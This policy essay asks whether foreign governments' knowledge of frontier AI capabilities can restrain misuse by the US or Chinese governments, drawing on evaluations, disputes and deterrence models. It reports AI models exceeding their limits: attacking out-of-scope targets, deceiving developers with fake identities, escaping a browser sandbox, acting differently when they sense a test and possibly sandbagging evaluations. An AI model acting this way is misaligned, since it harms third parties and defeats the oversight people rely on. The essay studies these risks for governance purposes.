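# Whether foreign governments' knowledge of frontier AI capabilities can constrain misuse by the host state

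## The claim that foreign knowledge restrains a host government

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, so those two governments have legal authority over the firms and data centres involved. A government with this authority is a host state. Everyone else's access to the technology, and some of their safety from it, depends on what those two governments do.

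Some researchers have proposed giving foreign governments information about frontier AI capabilities, usually including model access (permission to run or test a model directly, sometimes before release) and capability reports (documents describing what a developer or testing body has found a model can do). One hope is that a host government will be less likely to misuse its AI capabilities if other governments know about them. However, most of the governments that would receive this information have no authority over the companies that produce it, and it is far from obvious that their knowledge could restrain a host state.

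### Who hosts frontier AI

Computing power is the simplest measure of the concentration. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. GPUs are the processors that train and run large models. China came second with 15%, and Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had marginal shares. Poleg, using Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier training, though he cautions that the database is selective and does not measure every national capability.

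The two host states, the United States and China, are closer in model quality than in private AI investment. American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, compared with China's $12.4 billion (The Next Web, 2026), yet the best American model led its nearest Chinese rival by only 2.7% in March 2026 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Both countries have released newer models since. Foreign countries depend on the hosts' models, but the hosts also depend on foreign hardware, because the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026).

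In June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule American companies on who could use their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", as quoted in The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order some weeks later. Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine*, a study for the Hudson Institute think tank, that it reportedly did so after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to give the US government access to future models before release.

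Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the White House's request. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun choosing which companies could have the newest systems. A White House official denied that the White House approves private releases. The government is also a large customer. Tech Policy Press lists seven firms, including OpenAI and Google, that had agreed by May to deploy frontier AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

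Most of the documented cases are American. China's government controls its own developers at least as firmly; Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, whom Fried quotes, says the ruling party erases the boundary between state, military and private sector. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the files needed to run them, so foreigners can test those models without asking permission. Outsiders can learn little from this about the systems that Beijing keeps to itself.

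### Three kinds of misuse

Host-state misuse can mean keeping frontier AI from others, using it to coerce other states, or using it to escape legal limits on the government's power at home. Foreign governments have a different stake in each.

Keeping the technology from others is the hardest of the three to condemn, because a government can have good reasons for it. If a model could help strangers break into power grids or make pathogens, limiting its spread is prudent. The United States has also long withheld its best equipment from friends. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* gives the example of the F-22 fighter, which America kept for itself while allies got the F-35. Withholding becomes misuse when the host does it to dominate other countries, but outsiders may be unable to tell the two motives apart for a long time. Many countries still have a strong interest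 in access. The same article points out that in cybersecurity, a defender one model version behind its attacker may lose because of a single extra vulnerability. Singapore's Senior Minister of State, Tan Kiat How, told parliament in May that his government had no direct access to Mythos and should not count on early access to every frontier model, a remark that ORF Middle East singles out as unusually frank for a small state.

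Coercion gives its target the strongest stake of all. Reed, introducing an interview with Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes on AI and middle powers, describes a dominant power that wants another country's land, a military base or a resource, and a target with too little economic weight to refuse. The dominant power could launch a cyberattack, but it could also use ordinary administrative measures, such as withdrawing access, cancelling a licence or putting pressure on a company. Brookings describes all of these as available to a superpower now. Other governments have a much weaker stake, and some will prefer to stay on good terms with the coercer.

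The third kind concerns the host's own citizens. A president or a small circle of officials might use AI for surveillance, propaganda or force to escape the control of courts, legislatures and elections. So far there have been disputes over limits. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for permission to use it for any lawful military purpose, Anthropic refused, and the president told federal agencies to stop using its products. Fried sees this as a dispute over who has authority over a military supplier, and requesting lawful uses is far from seizing power, but the government did try to remove a restriction that a company had set.

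Other countries have a real but indirect stake in this third case. Allies expect a democracy to be a steadier partner than an autocracy. A more extreme worry is that whoever seized power in the country leading in AI might be able to extend it over every other country. Yet foreign governments have their weakest standing to object here, since most states, including those that would be complaining, treat their own constitutional affairs as a purely domestic matter.

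Information helps foreign governments most when their own stake is least direct. A government being coerced already knows it, because the coercer has to say what it wants. A government that loses access to a model notices within the hour, even if it cannot tell what the host has kept back. But a power grab inside the host state can proceed through procurement decisions and classified programmes that outsiders see late or never. In that case, foreign governments would learn things from use information (who is using a model, for what purpose and with how much computing power) that they could not work out for themselves.

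### The argument for sharing knowledge abroad

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the fullest case for spreading such knowledge in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider systems well beyond those of 2025 that could outperform top human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Seizing a state has required many people to cooperate, and soldiers and civil servants can refuse, but AI workers could replace them. The systems might openly obey one leader, be secretly loyal to someone, or be available only to a few insiders.

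Secrecy makes all of this easier. When Davidson and his colleagues wrote, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models that they used only internally, so a small group could have far stronger systems than anyone outside realised. If other people know that a project has powerful abilities in military research or cyber offence, they can act before someone misuses them. If they can also see who is using the models and for what, they can notice illegitimate use as it happens. Davidson's group therefore wants the information to reach several parties with separate interests, so that silencing one would not suppress it.

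Proponents have two answers to the worry that a determined leader would ignore this restraint. First, many people who would take power if it fell into their hands would not set out to grab it, and other people's knowledge may keep the opportunity from arising. Second, a leader who wanted to end the arrangement would have to take something away from other powerful actors, who could resist.

None of that requires the recipients to be foreign. The case for including other governments is that the domestic recipients may fail, and events since 2025 have strengthened it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reports, citing two former government officials, that CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, has stopped publishing its research and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear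 that the centre's findings could be softened. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times CAISSI's budget and answers to a different government, so it could hold on to a finding that an American president wanted to suppress.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat informing foreign governments about AI capabilities as helpful but not essential. The recipients they call essential are the project's own employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes. They would also inform allied governments "where possible", along with journalists, academics and civil society groups, because that too would lower the risk. They concede "a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations". Their analysis of mitigations is "specific to democratic nations", although they think many of the principles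 apply more widely. It therefore leaves open what a foreign report on AI capabilities could achieve against the Chinese government.

They also recommend, separately from transparency, giving more actors influence over development and deployment so that those actors can reduce the risk directly. Between countries, this might mean a formal agreement like the one Britain and the United States made over the atomic bomb during the Second World War, or spreading frontier development and chip supply across several states. Transparency alone is meant to help people see the danger, but it gives them no new means of stopping it.

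### The objection that a powerless observer only watches

A foreign government that can neither punish nor block a host state may be unable to restrain it, however much it knows. Even an essay in Forethought's newsletter by a British resident who wants middle powers to resist relies little on knowledge. It discusses what the UK could realistically do if the United States denied it frontier AI, and recommends using leverage, meaning the ability to harm something another government cares about or withhold a benefit it values. Middle powers supply chips and chipmaking equipment, and they give America diplomatic and military support. The essay argues that they should be ready to turn to China if they get nothing in return. The only information it proposes seeking is the documents that set out how government AI systems should behave.

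Events in June 2026 give the objection some support. European governments knew about the order against foreigners at once, and a French government advisory council said the "kill switch" that people had been warning about had materialised. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that in the same weeks, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models. According to Fried, a bargain between Washington and Anthropic ended the order.

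The episode was short and does not settle whether foreign knowledge restrains a host government. The order also shut out American customers and Anthropic's foreign staff, so the US government had its own reasons to drop it, though foreign complaints may have played a part. Foreign governments knew little beyond the order's existence, because the US government published no technical reasons for it.

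An older case supports the same conclusion. After the Second World War the United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, so the British government knew what it was being denied. Cooperation resumed in the 1950s, once Britain had developed its own technology.

The objection is weaker where the foreign government can pass its knowledge to people with power in the host state. If the host's own testing centre had stopped reporting, members of Congress, judges or voters might act on a British finding, and Britain would only need them to believe it.

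### Punishing, blocking and reversing

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterward. For example, a country that makes chipmaking machines might warn that it will sell none to a state that uses AI to attack its electricity grid. The threat works only if the host expects to lose more than it would gain. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. The same country might find and repair the weak points in its grid so that an attack is no longer worth the trouble. Compellence pressures a government to stop or reverse something it is already doing. If the attacks have begun, the country might halt its machine exports and promise to resume them when the attacks end.

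Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the host government has to back down publicly, whereas a deterred government can say that it never meant to act. Early knowledge is therefore valuable, since a foreign ministry that learns of a capability a year before a programme is running might still deter the host, while one that first learns of the programme once it is running can only try to compel. Denial is also easier for the defender than punishment, because a government can patch its own systems without any power over the host, provided it knows what kind of attack to expect.

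### From knowledge to restraint

Punishment and compellence work only if five steps all succeed, so they can be a weak restraint even when each step has fairly good odds. Foreign governments must learn of the capability or the misuse, believe what they have learned, decide that it calls for a response, act together, and impose a penalty in time to matter. If each step had an 80% chance of success, and the chances were independent, all five would succeed about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is invented, and the steps are not really independent, since a government with good access will also find the evidence easier to believe.

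The host government can influence whether foreign governments learn what a frontier model can do. AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, then withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration has not published its wider framework for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework bars sharing them with foreign governments.

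Foreign officials also need reason to believe a capability report, which may be wrong or incomplete. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise the possibility that a secretly loyal model could underperform on purpose when outsiders test it. They want independent auditors to have deep enough access to check what a company has disclosed. Without such access, foreign officials would have to rely on the word of the people they are meant to be checking.

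A cabinet then has to decide that the matter is worth a quarrel with a far stronger country. In many middle powers and emerging economies, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, debates about AI focus mainly on dependence, market concentration and subordination to other states, and shared large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks seem remote by comparison. That probably makes governments quicker to react when a host cuts off their access than when a report describes what the host could do to someone else.

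Acting together is even harder. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree an AI safety pact at their 2027 summit in Manchester, and one insider describes something close to a coalition of the willing. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico report, adds that he will need the assent of both the United States and China. Both might agree to shared safety standards, but a pact to restrain one of them would have to do without that country's assent, and each member would be tempted to make its own deal for access.

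The last difficulty is timing. Stanford FSI's researchers warn that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before suppliers and customers find ways around it. The Forethought newsletter essay predicts that middle powers will lose leverage the longer they wait, because the United States will pull further ahead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that a leading AI project could eventually do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If they are right, an embargo that takes a year to have an effect would come too late.

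## What foreign governments can learn, and who controls it

Foreign governments can learn a good deal about the capabilities of frontier models. Developers publish test results, a few governments run their own tests, and companies have disclosed some embarrassing accidents. It is much harder for outsiders to learn how the US or Chinese government uses the models, which they would need to know to detect misuse.

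### Six sources of knowledge

The easiest source to use is the system card, a document that a developer publishes to describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, the model's ability to work unsupervised, and its cyber skills. Anyone can read the card, including officials in Singapore, whose government had no direct access to the model. Outsiders can therefore learn from a card that a company has built a model they cannot use.

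However, the developer decides what goes into a system card. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI also judged for itself that Astra had reached "critical", the highest cybersecurity level on its own risk scale, partly because the model escaped a web browser's protective isolation in a test and ran commands on the computer underneath. A foreign ministry without access to the model has to rely on the company's account.

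Test access before release lets a government check such claims and learn of new abilities early. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, days before its release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI published the results on 1 December. The British prime minister received them before his 30 November speech about keeping people in control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Test access let the British government learn of the model's abilities up to three weeks before the public.

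Some tests switch off the model's safeguards. Public versions of these models come with classifiers, programs that block requests for help with attacks. OpenAI says AISI disabled them in one evaluation to measure the model's underlying capability. These tests are relevant to misuse by the host state because its government might obtain a version without the safeguards.

Incident disclosures can reveal behaviour that nobody set out to test. In 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists other cases, including an OpenAI agent that broke into a statistics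 portal belonging to Australia's Medicare health system. Foreign governments can learn about accidents and weak controls from these disclosures, but very little about the host government's policy.

Foreign governments can learn about frontier AI by spying. Satellite images can show how large a data centre is, and an intercepted message or a recruited official might reveal what runs inside it. Governments keep the results secret, so outsiders know little about how well spying on AI works.

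Information about how AI is used would reveal the most about misuse, but it is the hardest to get. AISI has published an analysis of the tasks AI agents perform, based on 177,000 agent tools, but a study of common uses across the economy cannot show what an intelligence agency does on its own servers. Even the developer may see little of what happens on a classified network.

The table compares what each source could reveal about the three kinds of misuse.

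| Source | Keeping the technology from others | Coercing other states | Escaping legal limits at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system cards | Can reveal a strong model that foreigners cannot use, but nothing about models without a card | Abilities that would help in an attack, but no plans | Almost nothing |
| Test access before release | A refusal or delay may be a warning sign | An early, independent measure of those abilities | Political bias or hidden loyalties, if testers get deep access |
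| Tests with safeguards off | The gap between the public version and one an agency might have | The closest measure of what a state could do with the model | Skills useful for surveillance, if testers look for them |
| Incident disclosures | Little | Methods of attack, though the cause may be an accident | Little, unless a government programme is involved |
| Intelligence collection | Secret models and the reasons for withholding them | Plans and targets, usually in fragments | Secret programmes, usually in fragments |
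| Use information | Which customers get the strongest version | How much computing power agencies spend on attack work | Who is using a model against citizens |

### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

AISI's cyber evaluations illustrate how much a foreign government can learn from access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, includes capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs that each used up to 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

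The other exercise was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from looking around a corporate network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's success rate is about 7% to 65%, assuming the attempts were independent.

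Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the sections that involve office computers, so AISI could not conclude much about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Neither range had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

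Zero Energy, a much harder range, addressed part of that question. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The models started without login details and had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI planted a weakness in The Last Ones but none in Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

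AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, excluding one lost to an unrelated technical fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. Eleven straight successes suggest a true success rate above roughly 70% on Zero Energy. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Diario TI, AISI had expected that no public model would solve Zero Energy in 2026.

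Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. AISI adds in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards switched on.

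In a separate test published in September, AISI examined whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions. It gave the model a simulated security assignment with limits on what it could attack, again with its cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside those limits, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers, and fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that AISI's main caution is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation.

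OpenAI, by contrast, found that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Both findings may be correct, since AISI used a cyber task without the safeguards. But a foreign government that had read only OpenAI's account would have missed behaviour that appeared in AISI's test.

### What a foreign minister could infer

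A foreign minister of an American ally who reads all of these results can reasonably conclude that American companies have models able to break into some fairly well-defended networks in a day or two for a few hundred dollars. Her own networks may have security staff, which would make them harder to attack than AISI's range. But an attacking state could add skilled human operators and a larger budget. AISI regards its results as a minimum, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

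The results tell her far less about whether the US government intends to attack anyone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the reason clear:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result if the US plans an attack ÷ chance of this result if it does not)

OpenAI sells general-purpose models to businesses, so it would have had reasons to build Astra whether or not any American agency planned to attack a foreign network. The results were therefore almost equally likely in either case. If the minister thought an American cyberattack on her country had a 2% chance before she read them, 2% is still about right afterward. But such an attack could now do more damage, so she has a stronger reason to protect her networks.

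A fair objection to this reasoning is that governments sometimes act because a new ability makes action easier, so a dangerous capability could raise the chance of misuse even when nobody intends it yet. The minister should adjust her estimate somewhat, but she cannot tell by how much from test scores alone, because that depends on the officials who could use the model and the laws that bind them.

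If a model sometimes attacks targets that its users have placed off limits, as the September test suggests, a foreign government that traces an intrusion to an American model still does not know whether any American official ordered it. Capability reports are also of limited help in identifying an attacker. In late November an AI-assisted attack cut off many of the online benefit systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. On the fifth day, TRT Haber reported that millions of people still could not use them and that the government had not announced who was responsible. AISI's results could help officials judge which models were capable of such an attack, but not who had directed it.

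Information about how Astra is used would change the minister's estimate of the odds much more. Evidence that a US agency had spent months running Astra against models of her country's power grid would be far more likely if the agency planned an attack than if it did not. Such evidence would still not be conclusive, because agencies also study attacks to prepare defences and to keep options open for a war they hope to avoid.

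### What the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute revealed

The best public evidence of what the US government wanted to do with frontier AI came from a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. They had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was running on classified military networks. The dispute over the contract's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons became public in February 2026, while they were still negotiating. Journalists reported the Pentagon's demands, officials attacked the company on social media, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement explaining why he refused to lift the bans.

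Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either of the banned uses but objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect military systems from hostile suppliers, and Anthropic sued. In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration trusted Anthropic, but two days later a senior Pentagon official said the designation still stood.

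The Pentagon put effort into removing a particular restriction and punished the company that kept it, so a foreign government could learn something about the Pentagon's intentions. That is weaker than evidence of actual surveillance, because a military that wanted only to settle who makes its decisions might have behaved the same way.

Press reports also described some of the government's uses of Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the US military had used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports did not establish what Claude had contributed, so governments that regarded the raid as coercion could not tell whether AI had made it easier. In April Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using Mythos Preview even though its parent department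 had labelled the model's supplier a risk.

AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in the same month. Its tests could show British officials how well the model broke into networks, but not that the NSA was using it. They may have learned that privately through Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States, but other governments had to rely on journalists, whose reporting on the dispute did not depend on access to the model.

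Foreign governments would probably learn even less about a similar dispute in China. Anthropic could refuse in public, talk to reporters and go to court, but a Chinese developer has no independent press or courts to turn to, so outsiders might never hear about a dispute with the army.

### How the host state controls the flow of information

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of frontier models. It lets US agencies examine powerful new systems first, and the threshold for coverage is classified. Foreign governments therefore cannot easily check whether the United States is holding a model back out of caution or to keep an advantage.

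The order also affected CAISSI (then still called CAISI), the testing centre that had been a public source of information. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. Its staff continued to evaluate models internally. The White House also had the centre remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, and a new national security memo left the centre out of its section on AI threats.

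AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the silence had lasted into November, although members of Congress had started asking about it in August. The White House dismissed one director within days of his appointment in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent leader. Some people argued that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, saw a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy.

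CAISI's cooperation with Britain did not stop completely. AISI posted a joint assessment with CAISI in July, after the order to stop publishing. It covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. One joint post is weak evidence of a policy, but the White House would understandably object less to a report on a Chinese model than to one on an American model. A foreign government that relied on American publications could end up knowing more about China's models than about America's.

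Foreign testers depend on the host state and its companies in other ways too. Washington has shown that it is willing to interfere with foreign access, through its export order and its brief request that developers withhold new models from AISI. Private evaluators face similar limits, because large developers can restrict their access or stop using them. Governments without a testing institute rely on partners. Australia, for example, agreed with AISI in May to share research findings, so whatever limits AISI's access can also limit what Australia learns.

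The largest gap is systems that companies never show to outsiders. AISI's November test took place days before a commercial launch, which gave OpenAI a reason to cooperate. A model built only for an intelligence agency would have no launch date and probably no system card. A developer could also keep its strongest model for its own researchers for months, during which foreign governments could test only weaker ones.

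The host state tends to lose control over knowledge of capabilities with time, because models with published weights catch up. AISI found that recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security. A foreign government could then study that level of ability on its own computers even if Washington objected, but this would not reveal what American agencies had done in the meantime.

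### What spies and insiders can add

The strongest reply is that governments have never relied on official reports alone. Much of what the public knows about CAISSI's silence came from unnamed officials who talked to reporters. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents describing the agency's worldwide surveillance, and allied governments learned of programmes that Washington had never intended to explain to them. Spies have reached equally secret projects. Soviet agents had been reporting on the atomic bomb for years when President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

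These sources can reveal what capability tests miss, including who ordered a programme and whom it targets. But they are unreliable. Snowden's documents came out years after some of the programmes had begun, and no foreign government could have planned on receiving them. A ministry that learns something from a spy may be unable to tell its allies or its voters how it knows, because that could expose the spy. Some governments also have strong reasons not to spy on the host state. Britain, which shares intelligence with the United States every day, would risk that relationship if American officials caught it spying on the NSA's use of AI.

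Advanced AI may make leaks rarer, because the soldiers and officials it might replace are often the people who might call a journalist. An agency that once needed hundreds of analysts to watch a population might eventually need only a few engineers with security clearances, so far fewer people could tell the outside world about it.

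## When being watched changes a government's decision

However a foreign government learns about dangerous AI, its knowledge restrains the host only by changing what the host expects to happen. Suppose that a host government is considering an act of misuse, such as using a frontier model to break into a smaller country's power grid, and that it weighs only its own gains and losses. It goes ahead if:

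B > d × r × s × C

- B is the host's gain from the misuse.
- d is the chance that other governments learn of it.
- r is the chance that they respond once they have learned of it.
- C is the cost that their response could impose on the host.
- s is the share of that cost that lands before the host is beyond their reach, for example because AI has made it too strong or self-sufficient for penalties to matter.

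The right-hand side is the host's expected penalty. Better information mainly raises d. In the table below, the host would gain 40 and the other governments could impose a penalty of 100. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real dispute.

| Chance of a response (r) | Share of the cost that lands in time (s) | Expected penalty if d = 0.3 | If d = 0.9 | If d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
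| 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 11.25 | 12.5 |

If other governments have an even chance of responding and the whole cost lands in time, raising the chance of discovery (d) from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the expected penalty from 15 to 45. The host's gain is 40, so it holds back once d passes 0.8. If the others have only a 20% chance of responding, the expected penalty never exceeds 20, even when discovery is certain. If they have an even chance but only a quarter of the cost lands in time, it never exceeds 12.5. Better information about the host can therefore restrain it only if r × s × C is larger than B, where r is the chance of a response, s is the share of the cost that lands in time, C is the full cost and B is the host's gain.

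Information can also affect the other factors in the host government's decision. Convincing test results may make foreign governments more likely to respond, and early warning gives a penalty more time to take effect. A foreign government that repairs its networks after reading a capability report reduces what an attacker can gain.

The host also has to know that others are watching, because its decision depends on its own estimate of d. A government with a secret source inside an American or Chinese programme deters nobody if the programme's officials think it is still secret. The government could tell them what it knows, but that might expose the source. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) similarly argues that international limits on AI development will hold only if states believe that violations "will be detected and met with consequences".

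Openly arranged test access avoids this problem, but the host then knows exactly which models foreigners have tested. An intelligence agency that uses a separate, classified model has little reason to expect that AISI's tests of a commercial one will expose it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that, to be fully reassured, a rival of the United States would need to verify both that the AI systems it knows about could not or would not help to overwhelm it and that no other highly capable systems exist. Confirming that no others exist might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

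### When penalties come too late

The share of a penalty that takes effect in time, s, matters more for AI than for most disputes between states. Suppose a penalty of 100 would build up evenly over four years, and the host expects to need nothing from other countries after one year. Only 25 of the 100 would take effect by then, so s would be 0.25. Restrictions on chip supplies could work this slowly, because the host can keep using the chips it already has.

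Patell and Guest study the extreme case, in which one state gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it can get its way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival, since fear might lead them to launch a preventive attack. They doubt that the advantage is technically possible, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept.

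Ordinary penalties would lose much of their force against a state that could overpower everyone else. States usually hold each other to their promises through later dealings, such as trade, alliances and new agreements, but Patell and Guest write that such a state might "outgrow the international system entirely". It would also have more to gain from misuse, and rapid economic growth could make today's large fines and trade losses seem trivial. Patell and Guest still expect concern for reputation to have some effect, because a state might prefer being an admired leader to being a tyrant, but they think this effect would probably be too small to make a promise of restraint believable.

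One remedy is to impose the cost before any advantage appears, so that s is close to 1. Patell and Guest consider an escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it kept its promise. However, the host would have to agree to the arrangement, and there may be no deposit large enough to match the gain from dominating other countries. A payment that the host never recovers works even less well. A government planning to misuse its advantage would gladly pay to keep other countries calm, so they could not tell it apart from a restrained government.

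Patell and Guest also observe that a government's intentions can change, either because new officials take office or because the same officials see new opportunities. Learning today that the White House has no plan to misuse AI would therefore give foreign governments limited reassurance about the next decade.

Uncertainty is more helpful in rivals than in the host. Patell and Guest think the United States could reassure rivals more easily if those rivals doubted that a decisive advantage was possible or that America would get one. But a host that sees some chance of escaping punishment may find misuse more attractive. In the example, the expected penalty is 50 when discovery is certain and there is an even chance of a response. If the host thinks it has a one-in-four chance of escaping the penalty entirely, the expected penalty falls to 37.5, which is less than its gain from misuse.

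Foreign governments would struggle to know how long they had left to act. Barnett sees no clear "points of no return" in AI development and warns that governments may recognise one only after passing it. He is concerned with keeping the ability to halt dangerous AI development, but a government deciding when to use its leverage against a host would face the same problem. Barnett recommends acting early, although this would mean asking voters and companies to make sacrifices before the government had clear evidence of misuse.

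### Why governments wait for each other

Governments may not respond to misuse even if they all want it to stop. In a simple example, five governments can each join a campaign of pressure against the host, but joining lowers a government's own payoff by 3. If at least three join, the pressure works and all five gain 10, including any that did nothing.

Each government has to guess what the others will do. Suppose that it expects each of the other four to join with probability q, independently of the rest. Its own decision changes the result only if exactly two of the other four join. There are six possible pairs, and each pair has a q²(1−q)² chance of being the only two to join. Joining is therefore worth the cost only if:

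10 × 6q²(1−q)² > 3

Joining is better than staying out only when q is between about 0.34 and 0.66. The left side is 3.75 at q = 0.5, which is high enough to justify joining, but it falls to 1.54 at q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, which is too low.

When q is 0.2, each government expects to be left nearly alone, bearing the burden of a campaign that will probably fail. If each of the five governments joined with probability 0.2, the campaign would succeed only 6% of the time. Setting r to 0.06 in the host's calculation, with a 90% chance of discovery and the full cost arriving in time, gives an expected penalty of about 5 against a gain of 40. Governments that doubt each other can therefore leave the host almost free to act, even when they all know what it is doing.

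When q is 0.8, the problem is free-riding. Each government expects the others to succeed without it and would rather save the 3. If several reason this way, the campaign fails even though they all wanted it to succeed.

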